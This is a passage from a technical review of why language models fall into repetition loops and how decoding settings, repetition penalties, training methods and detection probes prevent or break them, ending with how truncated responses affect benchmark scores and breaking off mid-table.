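Once a model has written the same sentence twice, it usually becomes more likely to write it a third time. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Learning to Break the Loop* by repeating a sentence up to 100 times in the model's input and recording the probability the model gave to each token in each copy. For example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". Their model had 750 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia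 text. They tested 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and 1,000 strings of random words.

After a sentence was repeated once, more than 90% of its tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off near a ceiling. Even strings of random words became more probable, though the probability of natural sentences rose faster and was high after only a few repetitions. The effect was usually strongest for sentences that were likely initially. This helps explain why greedy decoding is prone to loops, since it produces sentences to which the model already assigns high probability.

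People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.02% of sentences in their Wikipedia collection were immediate repeats, so the model had almost no examples of such loops to learn from. They suggest that it learned to copy whatever followed the same words earlier, which is often a good prediction because names and set phrases recur throughout ordinary text. In a loop, that prediction is correct every time because the model itself is writing the text.

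Chen and Wang repeated English and Chinese sentences up to 200 times and found the same rise in eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After one repetition, the typical token had a probability above 95%. After 200, that probability ranged from 99.75% in Llama 3.2 3B to nearly 100% in Gemma 2 9B, where the chance of any other token was about 1 in 66 million.

Even a very small amount of looping text in the training data can produce this effect. In the maze with the hard junction, Pipis and colleagues replaced one in every thousand training walks with one that only moved between the start and the junction. In the version where walks sometimes tried a wrong path, a model trained without these looping walks assigned a roughly constant probability to going back, however often it had returned to the junction, but when the looping walks were included, that probability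 rose towards 100% in most of the model's walks. In the version without wrong turns, at temperature 0.2, adding the looping walks raised the average number of returns to the start from 6 to 34.

The accumulated text can make a stronger model loop too. Later in the divisibility problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B found the sets of digits it needed and then kept rechecking them. When Pipis and colleagues had the teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from that point under greedy decoding, all five continuations fell into the same loop. From the earlier point in the same response, QwQ-32B had escaped every time. One possible reason for the difference is that the text already contained several rounds of repetition by the later point.

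### When escape becomes impossible

Chen and Wang calculate how long a loop is likely to last. While a model is in a loop, its context is always the earlier text plus the copies written so far, so the decoding rule gives a known probability to each token that would continue the loop. Multiplying these probabilities over one copy of the repeated text gives Q, the chance that the model completes another copy. The chance of completing m more copies is the product of the next m values of Q. Researchers can compute all of these values from a single pass through repeated text, without waiting for a model to loop.

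If the loop is a sentence of 20 tokens and each token has a probability of 0.99 in every copy, then Q, the probability of writing another full copy, is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%. On average, the model will write Q/(1 − Q), or about 4.5, more copies before it leaves the loop. The table compares this with a probability of 0.9999 per token. Plain sampling here means drawing from all tokens.

| Probability of each token in the loop | Chance of one more copy | Average further copies, plain sampling | Chance of looping for 3,000 more tokens, plain sampling | Top-p sampling at 0.9 |
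|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 81.8% | 4.5 | Almost zero | Never escapes |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 500 | 74% | Never escapes |

Top-p sampling makes a very likely loop certain. If the next token in the loop has a probability of 0.99 and p is 0.9, that token reaches the threshold by itself and the software discards every alternative. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. For any p above one half, a position is locked exactly when the probability of the loop's next token is at least p. The condition on p matters because a token with more than half the probability must be the most likely one. With p at 0.4, a loop token with a probability of 0.45 would be discarded if another token had a probability of 0.5.

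A loop becomes permanent only if every position is locked, meaning that sampling can pick only the loop token. Suppose that in a 20-token loop, 19 tokens have a probability of 0.9999, but the last has 0.85 and the next most likely token at that position has 0.07. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps both, so the model can leave the loop there. After rescaling, the loop token has a probability of 0.85/0.92, or 92.4%, and the model writes about 12 more copies of the loop on average before leaving it. With plain sampling, it would write between 5 and 6.

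Greedy decoding locks a position whenever the loop token is more probable than any other, even if its probability is far below 0.9. A low temperature can also reduce the probability needed to lock a position under top-p sampling. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before selecting the top-p set, a probability of 0.823 is enough at p = 0.9. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of "escape mass", the probability that remains on tokens leading out of the loop. Only tokens inside the top-p set count towards it, so a model may give some probability to a good way out of the loop that the software can never select.

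Under plain sampling, every copy leaves some chance of escape, but a loop can still last forever if that chance shrinks fast enough. If the chance is 10% on the first copy and halves with each further copy, the loop has about an 81% chance of never ending. The average of 4.5 copies in the table assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, but in practice the probability of repetition usually rises, as Xu and colleagues measured.

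When Chen and Wang applied these rules to their eleven models, half of the sentences were locked at every position after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model. With top-p sampling at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the repeated texts were still locked at the end of the test. None were locked under plain sampling. Chen and Wang wrote the repetitions themselves, so these figures measure how hard it is to leave a loop, not how often models enter one.

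Permanent locks explain only some of the loops that reach the token limit. On the structured prompts described earlier, 59 of Qwen3-4B's 360 responses and 54 of Llama 3.1 8B's looped until they reached the limit. When Chen and Wang sampled from all tokens at temperature 0.6, so that no position could lock, the counts were still 53 and 40. At temperature 1, they fell to 24 and 0. Most of these loops probably persisted because the model gave repetition such high probability that it was unlikely to escape within the 3,000-token limit.

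### Evidence from inside the model

For each new token, a language model uses many attention heads, each of which gives different weights to the earlier tokens. Some of them, called induction heads, are well suited to copying because they find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever came next. Researchers usually attribute the rising probabilities in a loop to these heads, according to Chen and Wang, who did not test this in their own experiments.

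Duan and colleagues recorded attention during loops in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. The model gave most of its attention to the beginning of the text and the last 128 tokens, a pattern they call V-shaped because the weights are high at both ends. Other researchers have seen the same pattern in normal text, but in a loop the recent tokens are all repetitions, and they received more and more attention as the loop went on. The model's internal states also became almost identical from one copy to the next, though nearly identical text should produce nearly identical states whatever caused the loop. These measurements are correlations, since the researchers did not alter the attention to see whether the loop would end.

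While a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens, and deleting a token's results prevents the model from using it. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) intervened in loops by deleting these results. Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, were given prompts designed to cause loops, and under greedy decoding between 93.5% and 100% of responses looped. When the software detected a loop and deleted the stored results for the repeated text, along with those for much of the older text, the rate fell to between 1.3% and 2.7%. Deleting stored results continually, without waiting for a loop, left the rate at 79.8%, so having less text to draw on was not enough.

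This experiment shows that loops depend on the repeated text remaining available to the model. It does not show that the attention pattern causes them, because deleting the text removes both the attention to it and any other information the model could have used from it. There is weak evidence that attention plays a role from a method that keeps the tokens with the most attention and deletes the others. On one of the two sets of prompts, this method raised the loop rate from 93.5% to 99.8% for Qwen and from 94.7% to 100% for Llama. On the other set, every response already looped.

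Other researchers have looked for individual neurons that affect repetition. Neurons are the small units whose outputs a network combines to compute each token. According to Lazaridis and colleagues, Tatsuya Hiraoka and Kentaro Inui identified "repetition neurons" in 2025 and changed the probability of repeated tokens by altering their activity. Lazaridis and colleagues permanently edited Gemma 4 E2B to reverse the effect of a single neuron, and loops fell from 13 in 128 responses to none.

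That result came from the same prompts and random seeds the researchers had used to choose the neuron. On 96 new responses, the edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4. It prevented five of the original loops but introduced three new ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. A version that changed two neurons did better, with one loop in 96, but its lists were less complete. The most convincing result came from the larger E4B model, where switching off three neurons reduced loops from 18 to 2 in 96 new responses. This edit also worked better than all five random edits of the same size.

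These edits are causal evidence that changing a few neurons can prevent some loops, but they do not identify a general loop mechanism. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated their search on other looping responses, the layer ranked most important never matched the one they had first chosen. In E2B, switching off the three neurons most strongly linked to looping left 4 of the 13 loops, perhaps because other neurons could sustain them.

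Stopping the repetition also does not resolve the original difficulty. When the researchers gave the two largest Gemma models a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the edits mostly prevented exact repetition, but the models often kept correcting themselves until they reached the limit. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that the models could not recall the facts they needed, which edits of this kind would not supply.

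## Preventing, breaking and predicting loops

### Raising the temperature

The simplest way to reduce looping is to raise the temperature. Pipis and colleagues ran their reasoning models on AIME problems at six temperatures from 0 to 1, and loops largely disappeared at the higher ones. But the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher, QwQ-32B. Raising the temperature doesn't correct a student's learning errors, so the student takes more steps to reach the same point, which matters when there is a token limit.

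The maze experiments suggest that raising the temperature is enough when the learning errors are small. In the maze with the hard junction, the model's walks were still far too long at temperature 1. In the maze where it had learned every step almost correctly, its walks averaged 29.6 tokens, compared with 29.9 for a perfect learner.

Raising the temperature may also fail to free a model that is already stuck in a loop. By default, llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, selects the top-p set first, then applies the temperature. If the set contains a single token, that token has a probability of 100% at any temperature. Transformers, a widely used library, applies the temperature first, so raising it can bring other tokens back into the set.

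Sampling from all tokens at temperature 1 avoids locks altogether, but its effect on quality depends on the model. On Chen and Wang's structured prompts, switching to it from the developers' recommended settings reduced the share of requested items that Llama 3.1 8B produced from 66% to 47%. For Qwen3-4B, which loops more persistently, the share rose from 34% to 40%.

### Penalizing repeated tokens

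One kind of repetition penalty, the presence penalty, subtracts a fixed amount from the raw score of every token that already appears in the text. Another, the frequency penalty, subtracts a fixed amount for each time the token has appeared.

Chen and Wang use log-odds, defined as ln(q/(1 − q)) for a probability q, to show why a fixed penalty cannot guarantee an escape from a loop. Subtracting d from one token's raw score lowers its log-odds by d if the other scores stay the same. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, a position locks when the loop token reaches a probability of 0.9, or log-odds of 2.2. With a penalty of 1, the position still locks if the token's log-odds before the penalty reach 3.2, or a probability of 0.961.

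| Penalty | Log-odds needed to lock | Probability needed to lock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 0.9945 |

These figures are the best case. If the alternatives have also appeared in the text, the penalty lowers their scores too, and the position locks sooner. The probabilities Chen and Wang measured after 200 repetitions correspond to log-odds of 6 or more for a typical token, so even a penalty of 3 would leave the position locked.

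A frequency penalty grows with each copy and can eventually outweigh the model's tendency to repeat, but only if the software counts tokens far enough back. By default, llama.cpp counts over the last 64 tokens, which caps the penalty. In ten of the eleven models, a frequency penalty of 0.5 with that window left 56% to 99% of the repeated texts locked in the loop. When the software counted over the whole text, none stayed locked. When Llama 3.1 8B ran with a frequency penalty of 0.1 over 4,096 tokens, the number of structured responses that looped until they reached the limit fell from 54 to 7 out of 360, but the share of requested items it produced also fell, from 66% to 43%.

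The multiplicative penalty divides a repeated token's raw score by a chosen number if the score is positive and multiplies it by that number if it is negative. A value of 1 has no effect, and 1.3 is strong. When Lazaridis and colleagues set it to 1.3 for Gemma 4 E4B, 22 of 30 responses to a request for a Rust program ran to the token limit with increasingly broken syntax. After the model had used Rust's writeln! command several times, the penalty pushed the model to writable!, which does not exist. The penalty also corrupted ordinary phrases, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". The code was unaffected at 1.15, and the larger 31B model did not have these problems at 1.3, but the test covered only one programming prompt.

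*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) reports a larger test of structured output, in which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote JSON records to match 200 real-world specifications. Without a repetition penalty, 97% of its outputs were valid. A penalty of 1.1 left the rate at 95.5%, but 1.3 reduced it to 23%. JSON repeats the same quotation marks, commas and braces, and the penalty lowers their scores whether or not the model is looping.

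Hollows also derives when the penalty changes a greedy choice. If the top token has a positive raw score z and has appeared before, a penalty of θ makes the model choose a new token whose score is less than z(1 − 1/θ) lower. With z = 20 and θ = 1.3, that margin is 4.6, so the model would drop a closing quotation mark that was up to 100 times more probable than the alternative before the penalty.

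The same repetition penalty can affect models very differently. Adding a constant to every raw score leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, so developers have no reason to prefer one constant over another. But the constant changes how much a score falls when the software divides it by 1.3. Hollows ran five models twice, once with 5 added to every raw score and once with 5 subtracted. With a penalty of 1.3, the two runs differed at 58% to 96% of positions, largely because two texts stay different once they have diverged. With presence penalties, the two runs did not differ.

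Applying the multiplicative penalty to log-probabilities removes this dependence. With the penalty set to 1.3, this restored the rate of valid JSON to 97%. It also weakens the penalty. On six of seven models, no setting Hollows tried suppressed repetition as much as the ordinary penalty did at 1.3.

Mild penalties can still help. On Chen and Wang's structured prompts, a multiplicative penalty of 1.1 over 4,096 tokens reduced the number of responses that looped until the token limit from 59 to 22 for Qwen3-4B and from 54 to 4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models also produced more valid JSON, though this result is based on only 45 responses per model.

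### Penalizing repeated sequences

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only if it would continue a sequence that is already in the text. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and llama.cpp and several similar programs now include it. Before each new token, the software checks whether the last n tokens also occur earlier in the text. If they do, and n is at least 2, it subtracts 0.8 × 1.75ⁿ⁻² from the score of the token that followed them there. The penalty is 1.4 for a match of three tokens, 4.3 for five and 70 for ten, so a long exact loop soon becomes practically impossible.

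Well-formatted text repeats some symbols by design, so DRY treats line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks as "sequence breakers". It never penalizes them, and a match cannot extend back past one.

Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested DRY on three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. DRY reduced the share of tokens that extended a previously occurring sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. A control that altered scores equally often but ignored matching sequences left the share at 12.1%, which is good evidence that the matching causes the reduction. The measure also includes harmless repetition, such as a name or a stock phrase, so it is not a count of loops. Turning off the breakers reduced repetition slightly more, but DRY then wrongly penalized formatting tokens over 23 times as often.

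Chen and Wang found that the breakers can stop DRY's penalty from growing as a loop continues. If a model keeps repeating a line of JSON in which the longest stretch between two breakers is five tokens, the match is never longer than four tokens and the penalty never exceeds 2.45, however often the line repeats. For a longest stretch of g tokens, with g at least 3, the maximum penalty is 0.8 × 1.75^(g − 3). DRY then acts like the fixed penalties in the table above on structured text, where models loop most.

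To test this, Chen and Wang inserted colons into repeated sentences. With a colon after every six tokens, 61% of the texts that locked under top-p sampling stayed locked when they added DRY, compared with 0.2% with a colon after every eight. When they used semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked all 2,843 texts. The same boundary appeared when models wrote freely. Six models produced 199 loops with DRY switched on, and none had a stretch of more than seven tokens without a breaker.

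Their remedy is a count term, which depends on how often a continuation has occurred and ignores breakers. The software counts how many times the last 24 tokens have already been followed by the same next token. Once that count, c, reaches 2, it subtracts 0.8 × 3^(c − 2) from the token's score, which is 0.8 at a count of 2, 7.2 at 4 and 65 at 6. The combined version applies the larger of the two penalties.

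The next table gives the results for 1,800 structured responses, 360 from each of five models.

| Setting | Responses with a loop | Responses looping to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY and the count term | 34 | 0 |
| With the count term alone | 92 | 1 |

DRY more than halved the number of loops, but the rest nearly always ran to the limit. With the count term, loops still started but soon ended, typically after five or six copies in the two models for which Chen and Wang report this figure.

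DRY also made the models worse at mathematics. Chen and Wang tested two models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems, and MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. The last three columns show the change from the recommended settings, in percentage points.

| Model and test | Accuracy at recommended settings | DRY | DRY and count term | Count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 | −2.1 | −0.6 |
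| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 | −13.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 | −10.8 | −1.0 |

Derivations repeat expressions from one line to the next, and DRY penalizes the repetition after a few tokens. In one response with DRY, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. More often it ran out of tokens, as it did on 58 of the 85 MATH-500 problems it lost. Few of the losses were format failures. When Chen and Wang also accepted answers outside the required template, DRY still lowered scores by 2.6 to 13.8 points.

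Weidmann and colleagues, however, found that Llama 3 70B's accuracy on GSM8K was practically the same with and without DRY. Their model was much larger than Chen and Wang's, and GSM8K is easier than MATH-500. Their software also looked for matches only in the last 1,024 tokens, while Chen and Wang used 4,096. When Chen and Wang switched to 1,024, Qwen3-4B's loss on MATH-500 shrank from 14.2 points to 9.2, so the range explains part of the difference. Neither study tested a large model on MATH-500.

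DRY also interferes when a user wants repetition. On tasks such as writing a sentence eight times, it cut the success rate from over 90% to about 10%. In another set of tasks, every record had to include the same fixed note, and neither model produced any correct records with DRY because extra spaces appeared in the later copies. The count term alone preserved about half of the requested copying that DRY prevented. But on four of the five models, it produced 4 to 7 points fewer of the requested list items than DRY, because DRY pushes a model towards entries it has not yet written.

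### Training models not to loop

Unlike decoding rules, training changes the model itself and can lower the probability of repetition directly. Researchers have tried this since at least 2020, when Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training, which adds a term to the training loss that reduces the probability of tokens the model has already used. DITTO, from the 2022 paper *Learning to Break the Loop*, trains the model on artificially repeated sentences to give the repeats less probability. Lee and colleagues object that such methods discourage the repeated token without indicating a good replacement, and that they can make the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

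Lee and colleagues designed their own methods, FOCUS and RePAIR, for pruned models, from which developers have removed parts of the network to save memory and time. Pruning makes looping much more common. In the Llama model under greedy decoding, it raised the share of repetitive continuations from 26.6% to about 63%. Developers use both methods while retraining the pruned model to recover lost abilities. FOCUS trains it to imitate the original model, with extra weight on tokens about which the original is confident. RePAIR finds the point where a loop began, generates a second continuation that does not loop, and trains the model to prefer it. Lee and colleagues report that both methods consistently reduced repetition but made text prediction slightly worse.

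Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, describes Antidoom, a method that finds the token that starts a loop and trains the model to prefer sensible alternatives at that position, leaving its other probabilities largely unchanged. In an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B model, loops on hard mathematics and programming prompts fell from 10.2% of responses to 1.4%, and test scores rose.

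Lazaridis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B in the same way, using 20,000 pairs of preferred and rejected tokens. On 400 new prompts, Liquid AI's detector flagged 181 responses before training and none after, and accuracy did not fall on seven other tests. That result depended on stopping the training early. A model trained on the full set of pairs looped in 26 responses and did much worse on six of the seven tests. The method also needs enough loops to learn from. With Gemma 4 E4B, the procedure produced only 2,080 pairs, and the model looped in 18 of 96 responses both before and after training.

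Even the successful version often failed to produce a complete response. Of the 181 responses that had looped, 68 now ended normally. The other 113 still ran to the token limit, though the detector found no repetition in them. An evaluator would mark most of those 113 wrong, just as before.

For future work, Pipis and colleagues suggest making the teacher's reasoning easier to learn by adding short hints at the steps the student finds hardest. This would address the learning errors that they think cause many loops.

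### Stopping a loop during generation

Software can also wait for a loop to begin before intervening, which leaves other responses unchanged. LoopGuard, the method that deletes stored results for repeated text, examines the last 256 tokens for three signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a run of tokens to which the model gave a probability above 90%. It intervenes if at least two signs appear and the repetition persists through further checks.

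When Xu and colleagues relied on high probabilities alone, 35.4% of responses to their loop-inducing prompts still looped, compared with 1.3% for the full LoopGuard method, which combines the signs. High probabilities don't always indicate a loop, since a model can also assign them to text such as standard formatting. LoopGuard intervened three to five times in a typical response, mostly after 800 to 1,300 tokens, and shortened the average response from about 2,400 or 2,500 tokens to between 1,300 and 1,500. It did not lower the model's score on a set of questions that require facts from several documents, where the model scored 53.6 out of 100 with LoopGuard and 50.5 without it.

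The loop rate counts only responses that run almost to the 2,500-token limit, so it leaves out responses that loop for a while and then end. Xu and colleagues note that LoopGuard may miss text that repeats ideas in new words.

Reworded repetition may be easier to detect from a model's internal states than from its text. Word Salad Chopper, which Wenya Xie and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a reasoning model's internal states to detect unproductive reasoning. De Negri and colleagues point out that researchers usually score such detectors on how well they classify pieces of text as looping or not looping. A high score does not show that a detector catches loops early enough to save many tokens.

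### Warning before a loop starts

De Negri and colleagues separate three tasks that a monitor might perform. It can classify a finished response as looping or not, detect a loop already under way, or predict a loop before it begins, while the software can still prevent it entirely.

The usual measure for classification is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen looping response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. De Negri and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the text and flags the last token of any response that reaches the token limit. Its AUROC was between 0.9988 and 0.9995 on the three models, higher than that of most monitors that use the text or the model's internal state. It scores this high because, by the study's definition, every looping response reaches the limit, and very few healthy ones do. The rule is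 useless as a warning because it typically flagged a loop 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop had started.

To measure warnings, the researchers needed to know where each loop began. Claude Sonnet 5, which judged the responses, also quoted the start of each loop, and the human reviewers kept that position for 74% to 92% of confirmed loops. The researchers then trained linear probes to give high scores from 256 tokens before the loop onwards. The probes compute a score for each token from a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the model. The researchers set each alarm threshold on separate validation data so that at most 5% of healthy responses would trigger it, and kept that threshold for the test.

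| Model | Loops with a first alarm before the start | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 66–72% | 172–232 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 | More than half | 137 tokens before with the basic probe |
| Mistral | 26–39% | 44–108 tokens after |

Across the main probes for Apertus and Llama, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop, and for each model it varied with the version of the probe. The more elaborate versions add trained weights to the layers below the probe and need a second pass through those layers. They flagged many more of the tokens before a loop, but they seldom turned a late first alarm into an early one.

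On Mistral, the probes detected 99% of the loops, but usually after they had started. The researchers suggest that Mistral's internal state may contain little or no sign of a loop before it begins. On all three models, monitors that measured text repetition or model confidence did not give early warnings much more often than random alarms would.

The successful warnings may partly reflect response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began later than most healthy responses ended, so a probe that only recognized long responses would sometimes seem to predict a loop. The basic probes also did worse on prompts from two sources excluded from training, where only 20% of first alarms on Llama's loops came before the loop started. The elaborate probes did better on these prompts, and on Apertus they warned before almost all of the loops, though there were only 24.

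False alarms limit what software could do with a warning. Apertus loops in 3.2% of responses, or 32 in 1,000. A probe that caught all 32 and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 968 would raise about 80 alarms, 48 of them false. Stopping every flagged response would cut off more healthy responses than loops. Resampling from the point of the alarm would do less harm, but De Negri and colleagues have not yet tested any intervention.

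### How loop prevention changes test scores

Decoding settings that prevent loops also affect responses that would never have looped. Switching on DRY lowers Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 from 83.0% to 68.8%. Such settings may also raise scores by letting a model finish problems it would otherwise have lost to looping.

Any choice of decoding settings favors some models over others. Greedy decoding without a penalty lowers the scores of models that loop easily, while a strong penalty lowers the scores of models that need to copy expressions or write JSON. Artificial Analysis uses each developer's recommended settings, which avoids handicapping a model with unsuitable ones, but part of the gap between two models may then come from the settings. Evaluators can measure that part by running the same questions with and without the loop-prevention setting and reporting accuracy for both, along with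 the number of responses that reached the token limit.

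## Running out of tokens without repeating

When a response is truncated, the model may have been looping, still making progress, or checking an answer it had already found. All three cases usually have the same stop reason in the log, but they need different remedies.

| What the model was doing at the limit | Effect of a larger limit | Effect of asking for an answer now |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | Rarely helps | Gives a guess, unless the model had an answer before the loop |
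| Making progress | Often helps | Gives a premature answer |
| Checking an answer it had reached | Helps if the model eventually stops | Usually recovers the answer |

Loops filled nearly all the truncated responses that De Negri and colleagues collected from small instruction-tuned models, but reasoning models can also reach a token limit without repeating themselves. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B up to 32,000 tokens for each AIME problem. Correct responses averaged 12,000 tokens and incorrect ones more than 25,000. A limit of 4,096 tokens would therefore cut off many responses that were on their way to a correct answer. Raising the limit beyond 32,000 would mostly prolong attempts that were going badly.

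A token limit that suits short responses can make reasoning look harmful. When *When are likely answers right?* (2026) turned on Qwen3's reasoning mode without raising the token limit, scores often fell on three of six datasets, mostly because the models ran out of tokens before answering. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) had models repair faulty Python programs at several reasoning settings. At the higher settings, most models used all their tokens on reasoning and wrote no code. Only GPT-5.3 Codex kept producing programs. The researchers conclude that more thinking does not help models fix code, but runs that ended before the model wrote any code don't show whether its reasoning would have helped.

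Some models give up shortly before the limit. In *TopoBench* (2026), a set of hard topological puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 openly gave up in 464 of 900 responses. Those responses were all at least 22,000 tokens long and averaged about 42,400, compared with 21,800 for correct ones. They contain no answer, but a log would not list them as truncated because the model ended them itself.

### Reasoning after the answer is reached

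Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens come after the model first reaches its final answer. They tested five reasoning models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters on five mathematics and science benchmarks. After each model had finished, they divided its reasoning into steps and asked it for a trial answer at each step, using only the reasoning up to that point. They then counted the tokens after the first step whose trial answer matched the final one.

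This does not mean half the reasoning was useless, because a trial answer can match the final one by luck, especially on GPQA Diamond, where a random guess has a one-in-four chance. The model may also have switched to a different answer and then back. The measure requires a final answer, so it cannot show how many truncated responses had already reached one.

Stopping a model's reasoning as soon as its answer looks settled is risky. Min and colleagues applied two common stopping rules to the same reasoning. One stops when the model's confidence in its trial answer exceeds 95%, and the other after three identical trial answers in a row.

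| Stopping rule | Answer wrong at the first stop | Share of those errors that full reasoning would have corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 95% | 44% | 42% |
| Three identical answers | 64% | 55% |

Their own method, PUMA, first waits until the reasoning begins to repeat earlier ideas, even in new words. It then normally requires a confident answer that stays the same at the next such point. PUMA saved 26% of tokens on average without lowering accuracy, so the share that software can safely remove is probably well below 41% to 52%.

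### What the extractor finds in an unfinished response

Suppose the software cuts off a response to the earlier question about pens after "Twelve pens at €2 each cost €24, which is D. But €2 buys a pack of three, so the number of packs is 4". An extractor that looks for "Final answer: X" returns nothing. One that takes the last standalone letter from A to D returns D, even though the next sentence corrects that answer. If the question had no options and the extractor took the last number, it would return 4, an intermediate value.

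Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested five reasoning models on MMLU with a limit of 4,096 tokens. They found that 2.8% to 6.8% of responses ended before the reasoning did, mostly because of repetition. They then applied the extraction rule that worked best for each model. Some of these rules look for phrases such as "the correct answer is B", and others only for option letters. The last three columns break down the unfinished responses.

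| Model | Unfinished | Rule looks for | Right | Wrong | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% | Phrase | 37.1% | 32.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.9% | Phrase | 33.8% | 22.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.2% | Letter | 42.1% | 53.6% | 4.4% |
| Llama 8B distilled from R1 | 6.7% | Letter | 26.6% | 65.7% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B distilled from R1 | 6.8% | Phrase | 25.5% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

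The letter rules nearly always returned an answer, but it was often wrong. For the distilled Llama model, 29% of the returned answers were right, barely better than guessing among four options. When the phrase rules returned an answer, it was right 54% to 60% of the time. Correct answers taken from responses in which the model had not finished reasoning added 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points to each model's overall score.

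Unfinished reasoning can also reach a user as if it were the answer. *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes the model checking a solution against one integer after another until it reached a limit of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The interface then returned part of the reasoning without labeling it as reasoning, so the user's software treated it as the answer. The user estimated that this happened in 3% to 5% of requests. Other users described similar problems, but one person who replied could not reproduce the original one.

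### Recovering an answer

The most direct remedy is to raise the token limit. The score then reflects what the model can do with more computation, and two models' scores are comparable only if both had enough tokens. A larger limit uses more computation, much of it on loops and failing attempts.

Alternatively, the software can end the reasoning at the limit and make the model answer. Hosseini and colleagues add the heading "Final Answer" and the start of a sentence stating the answer, which the model completes. They do this even in the baseline runs without early stopping, so that every method produces an answer. The score then measures how well the model answers within a fixed budget, including any guesses. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time on a four-option test but almost never on AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999. Hosseini and colleagues found that the model's confidence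 tends to rise during long reasoning even when the answer is wrong, so it is little help in identifying guesses.

Jo and colleagues prompt the model a second time, a method they call Answer Regeneration. The second prompt contains the original question, the model's full response, and the word "Answer:", and is run with reasoning mode switched off. For multiple-choice questions, the software can then compare the probabilities of the options. For open questions, it extracts the answer from the short new text. The researchers used this method on every response, truncated or not.

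Answer Regeneration raised MMLU scores by 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points over the best extraction rule for each model. Qwen3-32B gained the most, rising from 82.1% to 87.1%. Unfinished responses made up 2.8% of its total, and over a third of those were already scored as correct under the extraction rule, so they can account for at most 1.8 of the 5 points. The rest must come from finished responses whose answers were not extracted or were extracted incorrectly.

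The second prompt also changes what the score measures. Comparing probabilities produces an answer even if the reasoning had not reached one, and that answer may depend little on the reasoning. Qwen3-32B scored 78.4% on MMLU with no reasoning. Jo and colleagues also note that the new answer sometimes differs from one the model had already stated. If another model answers the second prompt, its knowledge can affect the score too. The distilled Llama model scored 68.8% when it answered the second prompt itself and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend using the same model for both steps.

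### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. Critics replied that the test had caused many of the failures, partly through its token limit.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move, and a single illegal move made the solution wrong. The limit was 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analyzed 25 responses per model at each puzzle size.

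Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, though most were far below the token limit. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt did not help on either of the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. They concluded that the models had fundamental limitations in reasoning. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treated the result as further evidence that such models do not reason reliably beyond what their training covers.

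*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, first argued that the solutions exceeded the token limit. The calculation assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks. In practice, models write the list once. A puzzle with n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen's corrected version allows about 10 tokens per move.

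| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the list | First wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
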